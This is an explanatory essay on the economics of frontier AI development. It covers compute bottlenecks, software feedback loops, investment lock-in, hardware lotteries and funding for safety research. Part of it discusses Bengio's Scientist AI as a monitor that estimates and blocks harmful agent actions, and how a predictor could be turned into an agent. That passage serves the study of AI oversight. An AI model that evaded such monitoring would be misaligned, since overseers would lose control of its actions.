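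The remaining explanation is AI's own contribution to research, and most of the evidence for it comes from one company. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The size of the speedup is less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and the speedup drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

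Ruling out training compute does not rule out experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a simple model of software progress:

$$\text{progress}\propto(\text{labor})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to double its research compute too. Progress then doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labor's 55% share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

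Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the resulting split of credit between AI and compute assumes that the company could buy or reassign chips without paying much more for each one. That is doubtful in a year when chip rental prices rose about 30%, according to Epoch AI. Steep prices would have discouraged Anthropic from adding compute, so AI would deserve more of the credit. But the basic objection is sound. Better AI and extra experiments can both be necessary for the same speedup, and in that case a limit on research compute would slow progress even at a company where AI does most of the research.

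Better data would settle much of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how it divides its compute and gave a first snapshot. For one week in July, AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Similar figures from several companies over time would show whether research compute sped up along with capability.

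Until then, the proportional model is more useful for estimating the effect of a change in compute, all else equal, than for predicting dates. A new training method or a jump in AI research labor can apparently double the pace while compute stays near its trend.

### Could software improve without more chips?

Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems that do research keep making better AI on existing chips. If such a loop started, growth in compute would no longer set the pace of AI progress.

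Whether it can start depends on how well labor substitutes for experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is near zero, extra labor is useless without more compute, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. When $\sigma$ is very large, either can replace the other. The table shows how much faster research goes when labor multiplies and compute stays fixed, using Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 for labor.

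| Elasticity of substitution | Labor ×3.5 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Tadepalli's formula) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| Very large | 2.4 | 6.0 | 55 |

In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double, which matches the third row.

The strongest bottleneck views, which Davidson considers ruled out, correspond to the first row of the table. But Anthropic's doubled pace is compatible with the second row, where even unlimited labor could not raise the pace above 2.2 times its original level, so progress would barely accelerate after doubling. The doubling alone therefore doesn't show whether the next hundredfold increase in AI labor will add a great deal or almost nothing. Predicting that also requires knowing how much labor had to increase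 to double the pace, which in the table ranges from less than 3.5-fold to tenfold.

Direct estimates of $\sigma$ are inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite results from two versions of their analysis. In the baseline, labor and compute were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of frontier models, $\sigma$ was near zero. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu also had little data on research compute or wages.

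Even if labor substitutes fairly well, the loop might fade. Suppose twice as efficient software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If labor has a weight $a$ in research, the loop speeds up on fixed compute only when

$$a\times\frac{e}{b}>1.$$

Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of $a\approx0.67$ and $e/b\approx0.95$, which multiply to 0.64. Each round of improvement would then be slower than the last. But this counts only additional AI researchers and ignores improvements in their ability. If doubling software efficiency tripled the useful labor, the product would rise to about 1.01, and the loop would just sustain itself. Davidson finds that a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models recently brought a large increase in research labor, so the loop may be close to sustaining itself.

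*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which gets more AI work out of each chip, from greater capability, which reduces the share of research that only humans can do. When research tasks depend on one another, speeding up the automated ones soon stops helping because the remaining work has to wait for humans. The analysis leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it cannot settle Davidson's question about bottlenecks.

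Software and compute may also be harder to separate than the formulas suggest. Epoch AI says much of the measured gain in software efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger training scales. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips would miss those gains too. Data is another possible limit, since Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most software progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold, which is too wide to establish how much of past progress came from software.

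Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a runaway loop will start, and Davidson thinks it could go either way. Even without a loop, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. If a loop does start, slowing the purchase of new chips will do little to slow development. Slowing it will require limits on the use of chips that companies already own.

### Will compute growth slow by itself?

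The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, despite earlier predictions of a slowdown. Early in the decade, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued that growth would soon slow because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large models were hard to spread across many processors.

In 2025 Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because they do not know what it will earn. They prefer to pay for perhaps ten times as much, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide again. Each step takes longer than the last, since larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction:

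| Compute investment | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

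Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. By that estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend at the time implied. The effect could be half as large, and a determined builder can sometimes move faster. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

So far the slowdown has not reached the leading companies. Epoch AI assumed in its forecast that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

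One reason is that a company can avoid the wait by taking over existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from a competitor. This works only while other users have chips to give up. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

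After that they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise, compute growth at the frontier slows around the end of the decade, even if no one chooses to slow it. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, the slowdown will come too late to affect the development of the first superhuman AI researchers. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dates, it would come long before AI can do most professional work.

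Long lead times also make investment easier to cut than to restore. A company can move its chips from research to customers, or back, within days. But if chipmakers decide against a new factory in 2027 and change their minds in 2029, it will not open until 2033 or 2034, however much anyone is willing to pay.

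## Does today's building boom bind later decision-makers?

Spending that speeds up AI can still leave people free to stop later. It binds them only if stopping costs much more after the money is spent than before. Contracts, loans, share prices and the equipment itself could all have that effect, but most of them commit a company to using computing power, whether or not it builds superintelligence.

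According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless something seriously slows the pace. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, has fallen by 70% in a year.

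They therefore borrow more. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Individual data centers have grown too. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's first Colossus data center needed around 300 megawatts in 2025. Its successor, Colossus 2, was the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, at an estimated 946 megawatts. Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana would exceed 1,500 megawatts.

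### How binding are the contracts?

Five companies have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, made up of $1.3 trillion on leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion on other orders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, takes these totals from a Bloomberg tally and notes that some of the money is unrelated to data centers.

Not all of this amount is binding. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the footnotes in the companies' September accounts and finds that each company counts differently. Where prices or quantities can vary, Alphabet reports the most it could have to pay, while Amazon and Meta report the least. Meta's $454.5 billion is non-cancelable, and 37% of it falls due by the end of 2027. Meta could also owe up to $14.7 billion for cloud computing, but that amount shrinks if the provider sells the capacity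 to someone else.

Energy contracts last the longest. Alphabet's run for three to 26 years, with the last ending in 2054, and they generally include minimum payments and substantial termination fees. Alphabet's managers in 2040 may therefore be paying for electricity that their predecessors ordered, though they will be free to decide how to use it.

Meta's arrangement for Hyperion is much less flexible than it looks. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes the terms. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own most of the site, and their joint venture with Meta sold about $27 billion of bonds to build it. Meta will rent the site for four years from 2029, at an initial cost of about $12.3 billion, and can extend the lease to 20 years. If it leaves early, it must cover the bondholders' losses.

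How much Meta would pay to leave depends on the market at the time. If another company wants the site, the bondholders may lose little, so Meta can leave cheaply. If demand for AI has collapsed, Meta may owe a great deal. The guarantee therefore does little to discourage Meta from giving up superintelligence while ordinary AI services are booming, but it strongly discourages leaving in a slump.

### Chips wear out, but sites last

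In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A site with a large grid connection or its own power plant can therefore house several generations of chips. Whoever owns it in the 2040s can install new chips without waiting years for power.

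Six years is also longer than it sounds, because most of the world's AI chips are new. If installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, 60% of it is less than a year old. Suppose that everyone stopped buying chips tomorrow and that each chip ran for exactly six years:

| Years after the last purchase | Computing power still running |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 84% |
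| 5 | 60% |
| 6 | None |

Chips fail at different ages, and owners sometimes retire working chips to free up electricity for more efficient ones. But even if purchases stopped completely, the stock of chips would barely shrink for about four years.

AI researchers call this kind of reserve a hardware overhang. Suppose somebody discovers in 2029 how to run an automated researcher on a tenth of the computing power. A company that already had the chips could run ten times as many almost at once, while a company without them would first have to build a data center.

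The stock of chips may be the hardest effect of the boom for later decision-makers to escape. An owner who loses interest in superintelligence can sell the chips to someone still interested, and a government that regrets the build-out will have to supervise them or switch them off. If superintelligence is a few years away, today's chips will still be running when it arrives. If it comes around 2050, companies will have replaced them several times, and only the sites and power supplies will remain from the present boom.

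### What would a six-month halt cost?

A hypothetical campus has $30 billion of chips, which its owner writes off evenly over five years, so they lose $6 billion of book value a year. If a safety rule halts training for six months and the chips stand idle, the owner loses $3 billion.

The owner would probably not leave them idle. Let $D$ be the yearly write-off, $t$ the length of the halt in years, and $r$ the fraction of the write-off that the chips earn back by serving customers, after electricity and other running costs. The loss is

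$$L=D\,t\,(1-r).$$

If customers cover 80% of the write-off, the loss falls to $0.6 billion. If they cover all of it, the hardware costs the owner nothing extra, though the owner still gives up whatever the training would have earned.

Equal write-offs may understate the cost for new chips. If their resale value drops by 35% a year, the first six months cost $5.8 billion. The value of $r$ also depends on how many developers divert their chips at the same time. Chip rents rose during 2026, so a company that diverted its chips alone could expect a good price, but rents would fall if all the leading developers did so.

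Even so, the chips do not commit their owner to building superintelligence, though the expectations behind their price might. Suppose the owner borrowed the $30 billion at 6% interest and repays it in five equal installments of $7.1 billion. In the first year, it earns $9 billion from customers after running costs. It then stops improving its model while rivals carry on, and its income falls by 20% a year. It earns $7.2 billion in the second year, barely enough for the installment, and $5.8 billion in the third. An owner without debt would only earn less than it expected, but this one will eventually default unless it finds money elsewhere.

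The owner got into trouble because rivals kept improving their models. If every developer had stopped at the same time, customers would have had no better model to switch to, and the owner's income might have held up. A company with large debts may therefore refuse to slow down alone but accept a rule that applies to everyone.

### Do lenders and shareholders expect superintelligence?

The big cloud companies justify their spending to investors in more ordinary terms. Fitzgerald counts how often they mention superintelligence each quarter, and the latest count was zero for both Amazon and Google. Amazon instead said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, which would roughly double it. The companies may still have superintelligence in mind, but if customers keep buying computing power at that rate, Amazon can repay its lenders without anyone building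 it.

Lenders can influence governments as well as companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned on November 26 that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. According to Morningstar, the Bank puts the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion and thinks they could come under strain if hopes for AI revenue faded. A finance ministry that shares the Bank's concern for financial stability has a reason to oppose any AI rule that would suddenly cut that revenue. The reason gets stronger as more banks and pension funds hold the debt.

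Anthropic's investors are betting more directly on very advanced AI. The company's shares began trading on November 19 at $83 each, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*). It raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), so members of the public now stand to lose money if its growth stalls.

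In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will accept the rest of its pacing proposal only if the whole industry does. The indebted campus owner would behave the same way, though Anthropic's motives may have nothing to do with debt.

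Shareholders have less power over a company than lenders, because they cannot demand their money back. Anthropic's shareholders have especially little. Mowshowitz expects a special class of shares to keep the founders largely in charge indefinitely, which would make it very hard for ordinary shareholders to vote out a chief executive who paused training. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit.

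They could sell their shares, however. An investor who paid the opening price and wants a 10% annual return, without dividends, needs Anthropic to be worth $2.4 trillion in five years. At 25 times annual profit, that valuation would require a profit of about $97 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cash flow was $3.9 billion. If a pause made the $97 billion profit look unlikely, the share price would fall, making it harder to raise money and to keep staff paid partly in shares. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to halt a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been a public company for less than three weeks, so nobody has yet seen whether it would.

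Anthropic's contracts for computing power may restrict it more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz puts the contracts at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the IPO. The shares that Anthropic itself sold brought in about $79 billion before fees, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private sale. That leaves more than $560 billion to come from customers or new investors. Anthropic could pay for the contracts by selling a great deal of ordinary AI, but this would be very hard if its business stopped growing.

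### Who will defend the build-out, and who will fight it?

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and its legislature's audit commission studied their local effects in 2024. It found that a typical data center employed about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 once it was running. Construction workers therefore have more of a stake in the next project than in the one they have finished.

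Taxes create more lasting support. In the Virginia localities with established data centers, the industry supplied up to 31% of local revenue. Much of this comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value as it ages, so a county needs companies to keep installing new servers to maintain that revenue. The tax is the same whether the servers train frontier models or store photos. A county will therefore probably defend data centers against a ban but have little reason to care about a rule that only limits training.

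The AI industry is also spending money on politics to influence AI rules directly. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favor strict AI regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These sums are small for the largest technology companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spend $100 million on capital projects in a little over an hour. If they saw a proposed law as a threat to that investment, they could spend many times as much to defeat it.

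Building data centers also creates opponents. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a forecast that the world's data centers will need 171–219 gigawatts in 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, and argues that governments should require environmental assessments before any major expansion. Residents near proposed sites object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months.

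This feedback works against lock-in. Companies use the least controversial sites first, so each new one tends to be harder to get, as with hydroelectric dams. But a blocked project often moves or changes. When the Tucson, Arizona, city council unanimously rejected a large data center in August 2025, the developer switched to a design that needed far less water and continued outside the city limits. Opposition also makes existing sites more valuable because rivals can no longer easily build new ones. It may slow the industry while strengthening the companies that built early.

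### What if the boom ends in a crash?

Earlier investment booms left useful infrastructure behind. British railway shares collapsed after 1845, yet the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, because companies had already raised much of the money and started work. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber than their customers needed. One of them, Global Crossing, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The cables stayed in use under new owners who had paid very little for them.

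Railways and fiber could sit unused for many years and still be useful when customers came, but AI chips cannot, so the length of a slump matters much more. After a two-year slump, nearly all the chips would still work and might be very cheap. After seven years, a buyer would find mostly buildings, cooling equipment and grid connections, which would still be valuable but could not train a model on their own.

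A crash could slow AI development even for the companies that survive it. Suppose the world's AI computing power normally grows 2.5-fold a year, and a crash cuts annual chip purchases by 80% for two years. The total then grows by 24% over the two years, instead of more than sixfold. A survivor that keeps its usual share ends up about 21 months behind where it would have been. If it doubles its share by buying failed rivals' chips cheaply, it ends up 12 months behind. The delay would be longer if manufacturers cancelled chip factories during the slump.

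The effect on superintelligence also depends on why the crash happens. If AI companies fail because their models disappoint, cheap chips will not help much. But if they fail because they borrowed too much or interest rates rose, while models kept improving, the survivors would be buying computing power at a discount just as it became more useful. Either way, fewer companies would remain, and a crash could change who controls superintelligence even if it delayed its arrival by only a year or two.

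## Does funding one research direction close off others?

Money for AI buys particular chips, and those chips run some research ideas much faster than others. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for this effect. She includes software in the term and stresses that the winning idea need not be the better one.

Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had worked out much of the mathematics by the end of the 1980s, but a network needs vast numbers of similar multiplications, and the processors of the time could do only a few at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, do thousands in parallel. Hooker recalls that a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognize cats, and that other researchers did the same job a year later with two cores and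 four GPUs. Programming languages were also an obstacle, because for years AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules much better than neural networks.

### How one design became the standard

Most current language models use the transformer, a network design Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, so each step could start only after the previous one finished. During training, a transformer uses large matrix multiplications to compare all the words in a passage with one another at once. GPUs are very good at these multiplications, and chip designers have since tuned their products to them even more closely, as the computer architects' society SIGARCH describes on its blog.

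A design that needs fewer operations to train can still need more time on existing chips. Suppose a rival to the transformer reaches the same quality with half as many operations. If existing chips run the transformer at 50% of their top speed and the rival at 10%, the rival takes 2.5 times as much chip time to train.

Existing software adds to the transformer's advantage over other designs. Engineers have written code that spreads a transformer's training across thousands of GPUs, and the inventor of a different design may have to write much of it again. Developers use the same system for images and sound, which they first convert into tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes text. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) warns that any limitation in this shared system can spread to the many models that depend on it.

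Students learn the tools that employers use, so a company can hire people who know transformers far more easily than people who know other architectures. A new architecture also has to compete on benchmarks with transformers that engineers have spent years improving. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), shared tools and benchmarks give language models momentum and narrow the search for alternatives.

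Investors then put more money into the designs with the best scores, which pays for more chips suited to those designs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) names text diffusion as a method that could lose out. Text diffusion drafts a whole passage and then refines it, while an ordinary language model writes one token at a time.

This is the feedback in Arthur's model, except that here somebody can profit by breaking it. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model could save up to $500 million with a design that needs half the operations, so even a chip that cost much more to develop would pay for itself. But it is hard to know whether the rival design is better. A small test may not show whether its advantage holds in a model a thousand times larger, and a large test on unsuitable chips is very expensive.

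### Did the transformer win on merit?

A simpler explanation for the transformer's success is that it works better. The first transformers beat the best translation systems of 2017 after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compared transformers with Mamba models of the same size, trained on the same data. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. It did as well as the transformers on many tasks but was worse at copying from a text or learning from examples in it.

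The best model in the comparison was a hybrid. Only 7% of its layers were attention layers, the part of a transformer that compares tokens, yet it beat the pure transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. So attention has a real advantage, and hardware luck can't fully explain the transformer's success. The hybrid also runs on ordinary GPUs, so a developer can adopt it without replacing a data center. The commitment to GPUs may therefore be much harder to undo than the commitment to transformers.

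Some critics think that language models are a dead end. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* repeats an argument from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that errors pile up exponentially as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of ruining the answer, the chance that $n$ tokens are all fine is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If a model made one fatal error per 10,000 tokens, it would get through 100,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so they must be catching many of their own mistakes. The design may have limits, but this argument greatly overstates them.

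Investors will also fund alternatives to the mainstream approach. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company promises AI that handles the real world better than products like ChatGPT.

### Has AI research become narrower?

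Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for narrowing in an online archive of 1.84 million scientific papers. They picked out the AI papers, used software to sort the abstracts into several hundred topics, and measured diversity in three ways. One of the measures, the Rao–Stirling index, is

$$D=\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the research and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is larger when they rarely appear in the same paper. Two unrelated topics at distance 1 score 0.5 if each has half the research. If one of them takes 90%, the score falls to 0.18.

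On this index, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off in 2017, although some robustness tests showed a decline.

Company research was less diverse than other research on all three measures. The difference is less certain for individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organizations and made 12 estimates of the difference, using either the Rao–Stirling index or a measure of how evenly research is spread across topics. Companies were narrower in all 12 estimates, but only three differences were more than two standard errors from zero. Some of the narrowest organizations were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

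Their data end in 2020, before the boom in language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025 there were 3,720, or 19% of the total. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) reports that the share at language-processing conferences was already above 60% in 2024.

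The rest of the field kept growing, however. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,100 in 2025. Some older topics, such as neural machine translation, did not grow. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) classifies 34 of 150 AI topics as declining and 45 as rising. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers are becoming more alike as they concentrate on deep learning and generative AI, while the range of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed.

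Language models have taken a much larger share of AI research, but work in other areas continues. This can reduce the risk of lock-in, because a small community can keep developing an idea until conditions change, as neural network researchers did for decades.

The move into companies is much clearer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them on its own, and universities produced one. Academics still write most of the papers on foundation models, the large models that serve as a base for many applications. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 such papers from universities and 1,425 from companies. But most academics now study designs that companies chose, and often can't reproduce them, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training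 code.

Public money does little to offset this. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A pilot program that gives American researchers access to AI computing supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September for a center to run the pilot's permanent successor.

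### Is a safer design short of money?

If companies mostly fund what they can sell, a design whose main attraction is safety may struggle to find support. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, proposed one such design with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. The leading companies are instead building agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.

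To answer a question, an ideal Scientist AI would consider every explanation that fits the evidence and weight each by its probability:

$$P(y\mid D)=\sum_h P(y\mid h)\,P(h\mid D).$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $D$ is the evidence and $h$ is an explanation. The training data would distinguish facts from things people have merely said, so the system could learn that people lie without learning to lie. Bengio argues that such a predictor could honestly forecast what an agent will do without being an agent itself. His nonprofit, LawZero, published a formal version of the argument in July and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

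Scientist AI could also supervise agents. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if the probability is too high. Its estimates would have to be very accurate, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing harm, will cause harm about once every ten days.

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). By February 2026 it was planning to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026), part of which will pay for its own computing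 infrastructure in Canada (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

Governments have put some money into the idea, but the total is less than Anthropic spent on compute in three days of the third quarter. LeCun's company raised several times as much from private investors, probably because it promises better products. Scientist AI does not seem to need a new kind of chip, though. It could use the hardware and much of the software that companies built for language models, so spending on those models may help it too.

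Fortune (2026) reports that LeCun does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. If he is right, the main reason for building Scientist AI disappears. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which predates the proposal, raises the commercial objection that customers will prefer a system that does the job to one that only gives advice, so agents will win the market. Using Scientist AI to supervise agents partly answers this objection, because it can then make money alongside them.

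Someone could also easily turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and having another program carry out the answers. A user might pursue dangerous goals this way even though Scientist AI itself would have no hidden ones. It is also uncertain how closely a real network can approach the ideal predictor, and more funding for experiments could help settle that.

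### Why the order of arrival can matter more than the date

A supervisor for dangerous agents has to be ready before the agents are. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a general policy on this kind of reasoning. The policy, called differential technology development, is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies protect society from it, and substitutes provide similar benefits at lower risk. Scientist AI would be a substitute if it replaced AI agents and a safety technology if it supervised them.

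Suppose a threat is due at the start of 2029 and the defense against it at the start of 2031, and that each undefended year carries a 10% chance of disaster. Moving money could speed up or slow down either one by 18 months:

| Change | Threat arrives | Defense arrives | Time exposed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Start of 2029 | Start of 2031 | 2 years | 19% |
| Both later | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 | 2 years | 19% |
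| Defense sooner | Start of 2029 | Mid-2029 | 6 months | 5% |
| Threat later | Mid-2030 | Start of 2031 | 6 months | 5% |
| Defense sooner, threat later | Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 | None | 0% |

Delaying everything by 18 months leaves the risk unchanged, because the defense still arrives two years after the threat. Moving money from research that leads to the threat to research on the defense makes the defense arrive first. But most of the benefit comes before the order changes, since either cutting funding for the first or increasing funding for the second reduces the risk by about three quarters on its own.

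Real forecasts are much less certain than this. If the errors in the two dates are independent, each with a standard deviation of two years, the defense has a 24% chance of arriving first without any change in funding. Moving both dates raises that to 64%, a large improvement, but there is still a 36% chance that the threat arrives first even if the funder does everything right.

The policy also depends on people knowing which technologies protect against which others and being able to develop the protective ones early. Early development is not always possible with AI, because some defenses may only be testable on a model close to the one that poses the threat.

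### How much goes to safety research?

In Anthropic's one-week snapshot from July, about 6% of research compute went to safety and roughly 16 times as much went to everything else. This is thin evidence because it covers only one week at one company, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety.

Even so, companies may be the largest funders of safety research. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending went to research, which is only a guess, 6% of that would be about $300 million in three months, more than Canada and Germany together have promised LawZero. A company naturally studies the safety of the kind of model it sells, so this money is unlikely to go to a design like Scientist AI. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points to evidence that industry's dominance is already affecting what safety researchers study.

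Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI figures reported by Quartz. Most of that money paid for things other than research, but LawZero's government funding is less than a thousandth of that total and has to last for years.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a legal minimum for safety research, starting at around 5% of a company's compute and rising to perhaps 25%. Companies that don't want to do the research themselves could donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

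### Can anyone separate safety work from capability work?

A legal minimum for safety research is useless if companies can count any research toward it. The AI Futures Project expects most research to advance both safety and capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop this technique, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behavior, to make AI do what people want. It also made language models pleasant enough to use that OpenAI could turn one into ChatGPT.

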